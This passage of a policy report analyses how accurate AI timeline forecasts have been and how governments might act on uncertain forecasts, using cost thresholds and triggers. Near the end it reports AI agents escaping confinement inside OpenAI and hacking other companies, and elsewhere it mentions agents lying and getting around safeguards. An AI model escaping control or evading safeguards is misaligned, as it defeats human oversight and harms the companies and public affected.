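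AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* warns against quoting only the median from these surveys, because the spread is so wide. On full automation of work, for instance, the combined answers gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. If the researchers' median of 2054 had a similar spread, it would leave a small chance for the 2020s. Opinion also moved quickly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts still put it at 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues.

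LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that some of those low forecasters ignored or dismissed Google DeepMind's statement that it was close to solving one of the problems. Doing so seems to have made their forecasts worse, although it is usually sensible to discount a company's claims about its own product.

An older tournament shows the same pattern. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities for events in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. The experts' probability was nearly four times as high, so the result favours their forecast, though both groups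 had thought a gold medal unlikely. Across four AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The same forecasters expected far more progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they don't underestimate technology in general. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. Short-run accuracy was not reliably related to how likely people thought a global catastrophe was, so a good record of predicting next year's test scores is little help in deciding whose forecasts for the end of the century to believe.

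One group did forecast AI's test scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses forecasts from 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter. Half of the 421 expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The group's median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Its forecast was too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high on a test of fixing software bugs (88%, against 81%). These results qualify Todd's claim that "almost everyone" was too slow, although readers of an AI newsletter are not typical of the public. Respondents with early timelines were no more accurate about 2025 than those with later ones.

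### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed audit of a single bold forecast, its own AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and expressed the result as a percentage of the predicted pace. For example, if the scenario has a measure rising by ten points in a period and it rises by six, the pace is 60%. Taking all the measures together, they put the pace at about 65%.

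The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The accuracy of individual forecasts varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that AI would fix 85% of the bugs in a standard test by mid-2025, but the best system fixed 74.5%. The authors also thought they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point.

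The figure also depends on how one averages. Counting predictions individually instead of by type gave a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse indicator. In July 2026 they revised the headline figure to about 75%. A month later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it between 70 and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had come in low. Removing these predictions probably accounts for some of the improvement, though older predictions may well be less informative about the current pace.

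They also listed clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026, and the leading American companies had not reached the security level it described. Their largest numerical error was on how much the public would care about AI, though they wondered whether they had chosen a poor survey question to measure it.

In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, a closely related measure had been among the furthest behind. Such a large shift in three months is evidence that this contribution is hard to measure and that AI is moving fast.

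### The claims that missed

Few company leaders publish enough numbers for an audit like that, so others grade their forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. The prediction of an Olympiad gold medal was right, and the other four were wrong: Altman's about agents, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code, and a 2016 remark about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

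One hit in five looks much worse than Todd's verdict on company leaders, partly because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true ten months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error. Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would write 90% of code by September may be an example. Nothing close to that had happened by the deadline. In internal surveys cited by Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their coding 1.25 times in September 2025 and four times in April 2026. If those figures are right, AI was saving them about a fifth of their coding time at the deadline and three-quarters of it by the following spring. Staff probably overestimate the speed-up. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought its figures were too low.

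If the AI Musk forecast does arrive later, his date was still wrong by at least about a year, and possibly by more than two. In November 2026 even Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to advance very fast, thought that AI able to beat top experts at virtually everything might not arrive before 2028.

Altman's prediction is harder to score. He wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives him four out of ten. He was close to right about programming, since Anthropic's coding agent was already bringing in more than $500 million a year by September, but agents for everyday errands struggled to find users. He had also said "may", which fits even an event with a 10% chance, but the scorecard treated the sentence as a firm prediction, which is how most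 people would remember it.

Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and said that people should therefore stop training them. His score in the ledger is based on the number of radiologists, which in the United States rose 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That count shows whether his advice was good, but not whether his prediction was right, because a machine could read scans better than a person and still leave plenty of work for radiologists. Following his advice would have harmed patients by worsening the country's current shortage of radiologists.

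### The dismissals that missed

Only one of the ledger's 11 predictions, LeCun's view that human-level AI is a decade away, comes from a sceptic, and it is still pending. Sceptics' dismissals seldom include a date, so they are rarely scored, though several have proved wrong.

Two examples come from FrontierMath, a math benchmark. When Epoch AI launched it, the best AI scored about 2%. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says people felt that the test would be safe for years and that no machine would pass 5%. Within months, scores reached 10 to 25%. Epoch then commissioned a harder set of problems, Tier 4, and said AI might not solve some of them for decades. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini had solved 23 of the 48 by May 2026. QbitAI reported that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch had hedged, as Altman had,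 so its statement wasn't strictly false. But a reader who planned around "decades" would have expected the problems to last more than ten times as long as they did.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthroughs in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Six months earlier, Marcus had refused to say he was certain that AGI was not in sight, and he would have done better to be as cautious about Schmidt's forecast.

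Neither side's confidence has been well justified, but their errors differ in size. Company leaders' near-term claims about what AI can do mostly came true later than predicted. Dismissals of specific achievements in mathematics were wrong by years or decades. Broad claims, such as Musk's, did much worse than narrow ones.

### How far to trust the scoring

Todd's method has a bias he doesn't discuss. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and he scored them in October. By then a forecast that was too low could already have failed, while one that was too high couldn't fail until 31 December. Scoring early therefore finds more forecasts that were too low. He does note that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high. The bias can't explain the wide margins on FrontierMath, but it weakens his case on measures where the results were closer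 to the forecasts.

The forecasts are also less independent than they look. Most of the test scores rise when a better general model comes out, so a panel that underestimates one new model will miss on mathematics, coding and task length together. Outcomes fell inside Todd's stated intervals for three of his five formal forecasts. If those intervals were meant to hold 80% of the time and the outcomes were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still miss at least two of five about 26% of the time. Eighteen months of results amount to roughly one observation of one trend, and the next 18 months may differ.

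The choice of questions can also affect how accurate forecasts appear. Developers build new tests to be hard for current AI, so scores start near zero and can only rise, and companies then train their models with those tests in mind. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that even the "slow progress" scenario for 2030 in one of the institute's LEAP questions describes something close to AGI. But such wording would tend to push people towards faster forecasts, so it does little to explain why the panel's were too slow.

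A broader objection is that test scores aren't what most people mean by AI's impact. Todd agrees that large effects on GDP and employment haven't appeared, though he and most other forecasters had said they wouldn't by now. Epoch's 421 forecasters were nearly right about test scores but less accurate about real-world effects. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem (2% forecast, about 0.6% actual) and underestimated the companies' revenue ($16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion actual).

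The boldest economic forecasts haven't reached their dates yet. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 or 5% as a more reasonable baseline. If they are right, company leaders will have been roughly correct about AI's abilities but badly wrong about its effect on the economy. A policymaker who had learned from Todd's review to trust those leaders would then be misled about growth.

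Todd's rule of six to 18 months has the same limit, because it describes short-term promises about capabilities. Applying the same factor to Hassabis's "two to three years" would give two to nine years, and nobody has shown that the factor holds over periods that long.

Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued on 80,000 Hours' website that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for the chief executives' hype. His finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress supports that article. But he publishes his worst misses, including the 7%, and most of the outcomes he uses are public, so readers can check his arithmetic. His judgments about which company claims were "a little" optimistic are harder to check, because he didn't score the leaders on a fixed list of questions as LEAP scored its panel.

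Other records have the same problem. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. This record is unusually open, but its 48% hit rate is hard to judge without knowing how likely the writers thought each prediction was. That rate would be excellent for predictions they thought 30% likely and poor for ones they thought 80% likely.

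### When the date passes

Climate campaigners have a longer record of missed dates than AI forecasters. In *Apocalypse Now? Communicating Extreme Forecasts* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 had passed their dates without the catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty. On average, predictions made before 2000 put the disaster 22 years away, and later ones 21 years away.

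Rode and Fischbeck worry that people who see repeated forecasts fail will stop listening, even to the solid science behind the forecasts. Many of the predictions linked a physical change, such as rising seas, to a social consequence, such as collapse. When the collapse doesn't come, people may also doubt that the seas are rising. AI forecasters often link claims in the same way, as Hinton did when he went from predicting what deep learning would do to saying what hospitals should do.

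However, they counted predictions and did not measure trust. The evidence that false alarms change behaviour comes mainly from weather warnings, and it is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas of the United States by the share of past tornado warnings that were false alarms, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29% more people than expected. People there were probably less likely to take shelter, but the study measured only casualties.

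Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) surveyed people in tornado-prone areas for *False Alarms and Missed Events*. Residents who had been through more false alarms trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would respond to a warning. Tornadoes that struck without a warning also lowered trust. Forecasters who stay silent to protect their reputation therefore risk losing trust too, as do sceptics who say an AI capability is decades away and turn out to be wrong.

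Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found a milder effect for hurricanes. They asked residents of the Carolinas about two storms in 1996. Officials had ordered evacuations for the first, which largely spared some of the residents, but this false alarm had little influence on whether they left for the second. People could see on television that the storm was real and had turned. When the predicted date for an AI capability passes, the public has no comparable evidence and has to guess whether the forecaster was nearly right or had made the date up.

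In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people played a game in which they decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and a slight reduction in the rate made no reliable difference. Adding the probability of frost to the advice improved compliance and decisions. A percentage seems to let people see a warm night as an outcome the forecaster had allowed for.

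All of this concerns repeated warnings about events that last hours. An AGI forecast takes years to resolve, and most listeners will hear dozens of speakers before any one date passes. They may blame the whole field for one person's miss or forget who said what. In the courtroom experiments, confident witnesses lost the most credibility after an error, but everyone knew which witness had made the mistake, which is not the case in public debate.

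### The summer of 2025 and afterwards

AI forecasters had a series of false alarms in 2025. GPT-5 disappointed many people in August, Amodei's predicted date for AI writing 90% of code passed in September, and the AI Futures Project moved its median forecasts later. 80,000 Hours then published an explainer called *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, whose reading list includes the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The headline makes a change in probabilities sound like a new date for doomsday.

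Some of the damage came from how a forecaster handled the miss. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's forum, accuses Amodei of obscuring his failed prediction and compares him to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for grading his own forecasts generously. One essay can't show how common this view was, but it appeared in a community where many people take AI risk seriously and are more receptive than most to Amodei's warnings.

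No survey seems to have measured the same people's trust in AI forecasters before and after that summer. The evidence for lost credibility therefore consists of headlines, essays and the White House advisers' remarks. The misses did little lasting harm to the company leaders' standing with at least one official, von der Leyen, who was citing them again a year later.

The early forecasters then began to look more accurate. By February 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra already considered the software forecasts she had made on 14 January "much too conservative", as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). She had finished third among Epoch's 421 forecasters the year before. The AI Futures Project also brought its dates forward in the spring. People who had dismissed the early forecasters in the autumn had judged them on about the worst few months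 of their record.

Professionals noticed the reversal more than the public did. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and credit cards are a 7. Superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public moved from 7.18 to 7.25. These ratings don't directly measure trust, but they are consistent with a public that pays little attention to whether forecasts turn out too high or too low.

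Missed forecasts can also discourage experts from making new ones. Muehlhauser (2016) studied the history of AI forecasting for the funder Open Philanthropy and dated the peak of the hype to between 1956 and 1973, though he thought later writers had exaggerated it. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the field's early failures. Their caution was right for decades, but it meant that when progress sped up, most of the field had little practice estimating how soon human-level AI might arrive.

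## How should policy use a forecast that may be wrong?

A forecast can be badly wrong and still lead a government to the right decision. Suppose ministers are considering a safety measure against a dangerous AI capability. The measure costs C. If the capability arrives, the measure averts a share e of a loss L, and if it never arrives, the money buys nothing. When the probability of arrival is p, the measure pays on average if

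p × e × L > C, or p > C ÷ (e × L)

The last expression is the threshold, the probability above which the measure is worth buying. If the loss is 100 and a measure would avert half of it, the threshold is 20% for a measure that costs 10 in the same unit and 60% for one that costs 30.

The table shows what ministers do after hearing an honest forecast or a confident one, and how much they gain or lose on average, when the true probability is 35%.

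| What the ministers hear | Cheap measure | Expensive measure |
|---|---|---|
| "35%" | They buy it and gain 7.5 | They don't buy it |
| "It will come" | They buy it and gain 7.5 | They buy it and lose 12.5 |
| "It will not come" | They don't buy it and forgo 7.5 | They don't buy it |

Each of the two confident forecasts leads to one right decision and one wrong one. Exaggeration harms a decision only when the measure's threshold lies between the true probability and the stated one. A speaker who said 55% instead of 35% would mislead the ministers about the odds but would not change their decision on either measure.

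When exaggeration changes a decision, the average loss is e × L times the gap between the threshold and the true probability. For the expensive measure, that is 50 × 0.25 = 12.5. If ministers faced many such measures, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the loss from hearing q instead of p would average e × L × (q − p)² ÷ 2 per measure. Apart from the constant factor, this is the penalty that the Brier score adds for exaggeration. The average loss per measure would be 10.6 if ministers heard "It will come" and 3.1 if they heard "It will not come".

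Real thresholds are probably spread unevenly, because many early safety steps, such as hiring people who can test a model before its release, cost little compared with the losses they guard against. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the two thresholds would fall to 2% and 6%. Ministers who heard "It will come" would then correctly buy both measures, while those who heard "It will not come" would forgo a gain of 310. Confident predictions do harm when ministers are deciding on drastic measures, such as halting a whole line of research, which cost so much that their thresholds stay high.

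Officials can't calculate these sums exactly, because e and L are at least as uncertain as p, and the people who pay for a measure may not be the ones it protects. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study threats to humanity's survival, argues more generally that expected-value decisions under uncertainty are hard to justify. The sums still help identify which decisions depend on the forecast.

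### Measures that take time

Suppose the cheap measure is a team of inspectors that takes two years to train. The capability has a 20% chance of arriving within those two years, when the inspectors can't help, and a 40% chance of arriving in the three years after that, when they would avert half the loss. Assume for simplicity that their training is out of date after year five. The inspectors then avert a loss of 0.4 × 50 = 20 on average, which is twice what they cost.

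Opposite exaggerations lead officials to the same mistake. An official who hears "It's coming next year" will conclude that the inspectors would be ready too late, and one who hears "It won't happen for decades" will see no hurry, so both turn down a measure that would have gained 10 on average.

Waiting for better evidence can also leave too little time for a measure to be worth its cost. Suppose the government waits two years, sees that the capability hasn't arrived, and then starts training inspectors, who will be ready only for year five. If the 40% was spread evenly over the last three years, the chance of arrival in year five is now about 17%, because two years without the capability have made every later date somewhat likelier. At that chance, the inspectors are worth 8.3, which is less than they cost.

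A forecaster who gave only the total, "60% within five years", would leave out how much of that probability falls before a policy measure would be ready, which decides the question. A median leaves this out too. The hypothetical forecast near the start of this report gives a 22% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, before a two-year measure begun in January 2027 would be ready, and a 53% chance between 2029 and 2040. Readers couldn't work out either number from its median, 2032.

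A short timeline can also be a reason to choose faster measures rather than give up. A rule requiring companies to report dangerous test results might take months, while training inspectors takes years. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting at once and favouring actions that governments can carry out quickly. They concede that many of their proposed preparations would not be ready in time if the company leaders who forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029 are right.

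### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

All of these calculations need a value for p, and some critics doubt that forecasters can supply one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, though they discuss the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, not when AGI will arrive. They argue that if a government limits people's freedom, for example by banning companies from releasing models that anyone can download, it owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's number isn't one unless there are good grounds for it.

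Forecasters could justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, as insurers do with drivers, or by using a theory, as scientists do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Neither method works for extinction by AI, because there are no similar cases and no reliable theory of how it would happen. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who has spent years studying such risks, writes in *Extinction of the human species* that any event that could cause extinction is either historically very improbable or entirely new.

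Forecasts of extinction by AI rest on personal judgment, and these judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

Under the rule above, the choice between the two medians changes the decision only for measures with thresholds between 0.38% and 3%. For example, a measure that costs 30 and averts half of a loss of 5,000 has a threshold of 1.2%, so ministers should buy it if they trust the AI experts but not if they trust the superforecasters.

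Narayanan and Kapoor think track records can't show whom to trust about events this rare. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. The two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and luck affects their scores far more than that disagreement does.

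The figure of a trillion forecasts assumes that the two forecasters predict different events. If both predict the same events, most of the luck cancels out and about 80,000 forecasts would be enough. Nobody has a record that long on rare AI events either, and skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to extinction. The conclusion therefore holds, but the obstacle is much smaller than the trillion figure suggests.

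They also list reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens. They set aside the reasons for underestimating the risk because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. If anyone's estimates deserve weight, they say, it should be the superforecasters'. The record since 2024 counts against preferring superforecasters, at least on capabilities, where they underestimated AI more than the experts did. This doesn't show that their extinction estimates are too low, but it is a reason not to favour them automatically.

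A commenter on the essay made a more basic objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk.

The same reader questioned their advice that governments adopt policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high. Taken strictly, the advice excludes most insurance. It would also exclude the cheap measure in the first example, which is worth its cost at 35% but achieves nothing if the capability never arrives.

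They are more convincing about very large losses. As L grows, the threshold falls towards zero, until any probability that anyone names exceeds it and better forecasts can't change the decision. People who count every life that might ever be lived as part of the loss could justify almost any restriction with a one-in-a-million guess. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

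Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials interpret the numbers well. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They think an optimist's estimate would be about a thousand times lower.

Their objections mostly don't apply to the forecasts this report is about. They accept that people can forecast milestones such as test scores and economic effects, because those forecasts resolve often enough to show who forecasts well. Their complaint about AGI timelines is the familiar one about definitions. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the number, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought passing those revealed little about whether AI would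 replace workers.

### Waiting for science to settle it

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, worries far more about extinction than these critics do but is sympathetic to their standard of evidence. She compares science to a court, which throws out rumours even when they are true. Science's strict rules make it slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and the IPCC published its first report 94 years later. But she thinks a government with looser rules of evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI laws.

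For AI, though, she thinks the slow rules "have a serious chance of getting us killed". She cites a randomised trial that METR, where she works, ran in 2025, in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, the design broke down because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of having to do their usual tasks without AI. A policymaker who insisted on published trials would have been relying on a result about tools that programmers had already replaced.

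She still hopes for a scientific consensus strong enough to support technical standards "before it's too late". Scientists can study thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards, and she thinks they could agree much faster about AI than they did about tobacco. A reader asked her how likely this is, but she gives no probability. The hope is harder to rely on because standards take time to put in place. If scientists agreed at the start of 2028 on a standard that takes two years to put in place, it would protect people from 2030, and the hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before then.

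Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, wants to pause AI development now because he thinks the most basic debates about it will stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and adds, "I'm not claiming precision". He uses the number to convey that those debates are still open.

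Irving uses 50% to express ignorance, which is an unusual use of a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor would call it a guess, and Irving more or less agrees. He states both his uncertainty about the outcome and his doubts about the evidence, which few forecasters do. TIME's summary of the essay quotes the 50% but leaves out the caveat, so people who read only the summary may mistake the figure for a measurement.

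In an August interview with 80,000 Hours, he had explained why more evidence might not help. Companies train and test today's models on tasks at or below human level, and he expects behaviour to change unpredictably once models go beyond it. He gave the example of DeepMind's Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after the team trained it to write poetry. Good behaviour can fail to carry over from one task to another, so good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence of how superhuman models will behave. Asked when would be the right time to slow down, he said "Now", and he thought it a mistake to look for the exact date.

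In the terms of the first example, he believes that p is above the threshold for a pause on any reasonable estimate. That threshold depends heavily on e, the share of the loss that a pause would avert. A company that pauses alone may avert very little if its rivals continue. Irving said in the interview that acting alone would be hard, though he thought an agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough. If e falls from 50% to 5%, every threshold rises tenfold, and the cheap measure would need a probability of 200%, which is impossible. Public debate about AI policy focuses far more on p than on e, though an error in either can reverse the decision.

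### The case against giving officials one number

Officials may ask for a single figure even when they know it is uncertain. The economist Charles Manski calls the result "incredible certitude", meaning certainty that isn't credible. In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (2019), he observes that exact predictions of what policies will do are routine, "while expressions of uncertainty are rare".

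Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed US laws would cost. In 2010 it predicted that President Obama's health reforms would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the true figure depended on how millions of patients, employers and hospitals would react. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) suggests that the office publish a low and a high estimate for each bill, such as the values it thinks have a 10% and a 90% chance of being too high. If Congress insists on one number, the office could give it alongside the range.

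He also considers the excuses for false precision, including the claim that the public can't cope with uncertainty. He finds little evidence for this and says that people vary widely. This fits the trust experiments, where giving a numeric range reduced trust in the speaker little or not at all.

Assuming a single future makes decisions easier, but it leads to the losses worked out above and removes any reason to find out more. Suppose a test could reveal in advance whether the capability is coming. Ministers who put the probability at 35% should pay up to 6.5 for the test when deciding on the cheap measure and up to 7 when deciding on the expensive one, while ministers who are certain either way would pay nothing.

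The excuse Manski takes most seriously is coordination. If both parties in Congress accept the same estimate, they can debate the law instead of the numbers. He worries that this will last only until a disgruntled group points out how fragile the estimates are. AI policy lacks even this benefit, because no forecaster has the standing of the Congressional Budget Office. Officials hear contradictory predictions, each stated with confidence, a pattern Manski calls "dueling certitudes".

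### Scenarios and conditional forecasts

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to stop asking when AGI will arrive and to prepare for several possible futures. Military planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is, because it is plausible and would be very damaging. This approach suits AI because informed people disagree so widely about it. In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord contrasts Amodei, who wrote in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

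Governments need people who can evaluate AI systems, ways to follow what models can do, and places to negotiate with other countries, whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Other policies make sense on only one timeline. Strict safety rules in the next year or two are justified only if powerful AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs is justified only if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want officials to say openly which timeline each policy depends on.

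They don't accept that preparing too much is always less harmful than preparing too little. Rules that arrive too early can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. These harms are easy to overlook when the alternative is a vivid catastrophe, and almost any spending looks justified if the catastrophe is bad enough. In the first example, all of these harms belong in C, and officials who leave them out will set their thresholds too low.

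A plain probability also doesn't show what a policy would change. Sarma and colleagues therefore ask for conditional forecasts, which estimate the outcome under different choices. A hypothetical one is "a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 if spending on AI continues at its present rate, and 15% if governments agree to limit it". Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of an asteroid, whose chance of wiping out humanity is low partly because people would try to divert it. If governments took the low number as a reason to stop preparing, the number would no longer be right. The AI Futures Project's November forecast was conditional in that it assumed no deliberate slowdown.

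Conditional forecasts would be more useful to officials, but they are harder to score because only one of the conditions ever comes true. If governments never limit spending, nobody will learn whether 15% was a good estimate.

### Would a trigger come in time?

Officials who can't rely on a forecast date can agree in advance on a trigger, an observable event that sets off a policy step. Sarma and colleagues match the trigger to the policy. They argue that security measures should follow demonstrations of what an AI system can do, before anyone sells it. Help for workers can follow measured effects on jobs, and support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. They also say officials should reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is distant if, for example, AI completes multi-week software projects without help or does more than half of the work in AI research.

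The software trigger can be checked against the trend in METR's measurements. If "several weeks" means two, that is 80 hours of work. Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder at about the point when AI can complete one-year tasks, which take roughly 2,000 hours, or 25 times as long. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, as he thought this spring, AI would go from 80-hour to 2,000-hour tasks in about 19 months. If it doubles every five and a half months, his earlier estimate, that would take about 26 months. A safety measure that is ready two years after the trigger goes off would be five months late in the first case and two months early in the second.

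Officials could avoid this by working backwards from the level that worries them:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

With a lead time of 24 months and a doubling time of four months, the trigger should be a task length of 2,000 ÷ 64, or about 31 hours. With a doubling time of five and a half months, it should be about 97 hours. Both figures assume a constant doubling time, but the main fear about AI that helps to build AI is that progress will speed up. The calculation also allows no time for arguing about whether the trigger has been reached. A yearly review would be far too slow, since with a four-month doubling time the length of tasks would grow eightfold between reviews.

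Officials would struggle to observe the research trigger. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies hold the most informative data on how much AI contributes to AI research. Outsiders' estimates are unstable, as the AI Futures Project's reversal between August and November 2026 showed. A government following such estimates could have gone from no warning to a late warning in three months.

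Officials may also learn late of incidents meant to trigger a policy, as happened in the summer of 2026. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same name, AI agents began to break out of their confinement inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and the public learned only in August that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien want the technology banned, but they link the main events to reports by the companies and outside investigators. If a policy's trigger had been "an AI agent escapes its developer's control", the government would have learned of the escape two or three months after it happened.

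Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligent AI now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). If the danger is extinction and there might be no time to act after the first clear sign, a ban that waits for a trigger could come too late. But if a ban is as damaging as its opponents say, adopting one without a trigger is the kind of drastic measure where a confident forecast can do the most harm.

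Sarma and colleagues warn against treating triggers as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Officials find it hard to define a threshold in advance, and when AI crosses one, people dispute what it means. Sarma and colleagues would rather use triggers to prompt a reassessment. This is realistic about governments, but debating the response lengthens the lead time.

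Their own advice on jobs contains a better answer. They argue that governments can wait for job losses to appear before paying benefits to displaced workers, but must set up the necessary laws, budgets and retraining programmes first because these take years. Governments could split safety measures the same way, doing the slow, cheap work now, such as drafting laws and training inspectors, and leaving the expensive part until the trigger is met.

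The expensive measure in the first example costs 30 and, at a 35% chance that the capability arrives, loses 12.5 on average if ministers buy it outright. Suppose they can instead spend 3 on preparation now and 27 later, only if a trigger goes off. The trigger gives a timely warning in 80% of the cases where the capability arrives and a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it doesn't. On average, this plan averts a loss of 14 and costs 12.3, for a net gain of 1.7. If the trigger gives a timely warning in only half of the cases where the capability arrives, the plan loses 0.7 on average. It breaks even when that share is about 59%.

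## Can a confident forecast change what it predicts?

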